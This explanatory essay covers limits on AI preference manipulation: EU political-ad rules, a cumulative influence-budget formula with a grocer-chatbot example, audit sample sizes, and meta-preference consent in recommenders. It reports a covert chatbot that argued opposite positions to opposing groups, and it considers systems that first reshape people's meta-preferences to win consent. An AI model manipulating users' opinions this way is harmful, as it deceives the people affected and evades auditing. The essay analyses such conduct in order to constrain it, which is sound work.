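The political advertising regulation requires each advert to show who paid for it and which vote it concerns. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political adverts. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such adverts in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, but unpaid political posts remain on their platforms. The regulation generally exempts unpaid editorial content, so an article by an invented journalist would probably not be covered. It is less clear how the regulation would apply to a chatbot's own answers.

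### A budget for influence

The limit on preference change proposed in *Constructive Alignment* works as a budget. The designer estimates how far people's preferences would differ at each step from a baseline, such as life without the system. If Δ is that difference, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step } t$$

where *B* is the total budget and δ is the largest difference allowed at any one time.

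Suppose a grocer's chatbot raises a customer's preference for expensive coffee by 0.01 a week for ten weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her weekly differences from the baseline rise from 0.01 to 0.10 and add up to 0.55. If the chatbot then stops but her new taste remains, each further week adds another 0.10, and a budget of 1 runs out in the fifteenth week. Lasting changes therefore use up more of the budget than passing ones, which seems right for a limit on manipulation. The limit would also count against a chatbot that taught her something useful, so the choice of baseline matters. For an educational system, the paper suggests a human tutor as the baseline.

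The second limit is meant to control speed, but the formula restricts only the size of the difference. A system could jump to just below the limit in a single step. The formula also compares averages, which could hide changes in individual opinions if a company applied it to a whole population. The covert chatbot argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. If it had been equally effective with both groups, the average opinion could have stayed the same even though everyone's opinion changed. A budget for each person, or for groups with similar views, would avoid this.

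Checking a small influence budget takes a large experiment. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, Velez and colleagues could barely detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.01 with similar confidence would take about 12 times as many people, or roughly 30,000. A company with millions of users could easily run such a test by giving a random group an unmodified service. Outside auditors would need the company's cooperation, or a law requiring it.

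### Wishes about how to change

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A system that gradually introduced him to mushroom dishes would be changing his preferences as he wishes. If it always kept mushrooms away from him, he would be stuck with a dislike he wants to lose.

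Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising recommenders for preference shifts unlike those a random feed would cause. Ashton and Franklin object that the penalty ignores these wishes. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her say whether she recognises that preference.

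This would let users welcome some changes and refuse others, which a fixed budget doesn't allow. But it requires accurate forecasts of how a single film or post will change someone, and users would soon tire of a request before every item. They could instead set general rules, such as "help me enjoy longer articles" or "don't make me angrier about politics".

Meta-preferences can change too, though more slowly than ordinary preferences. A system could first change what a person wants to become and then obtain her sincere consent to further changes. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and leave open how easy it would be. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Millions of people might each agree to a feed that makes them more partisan, and this would affect their neighbours too.
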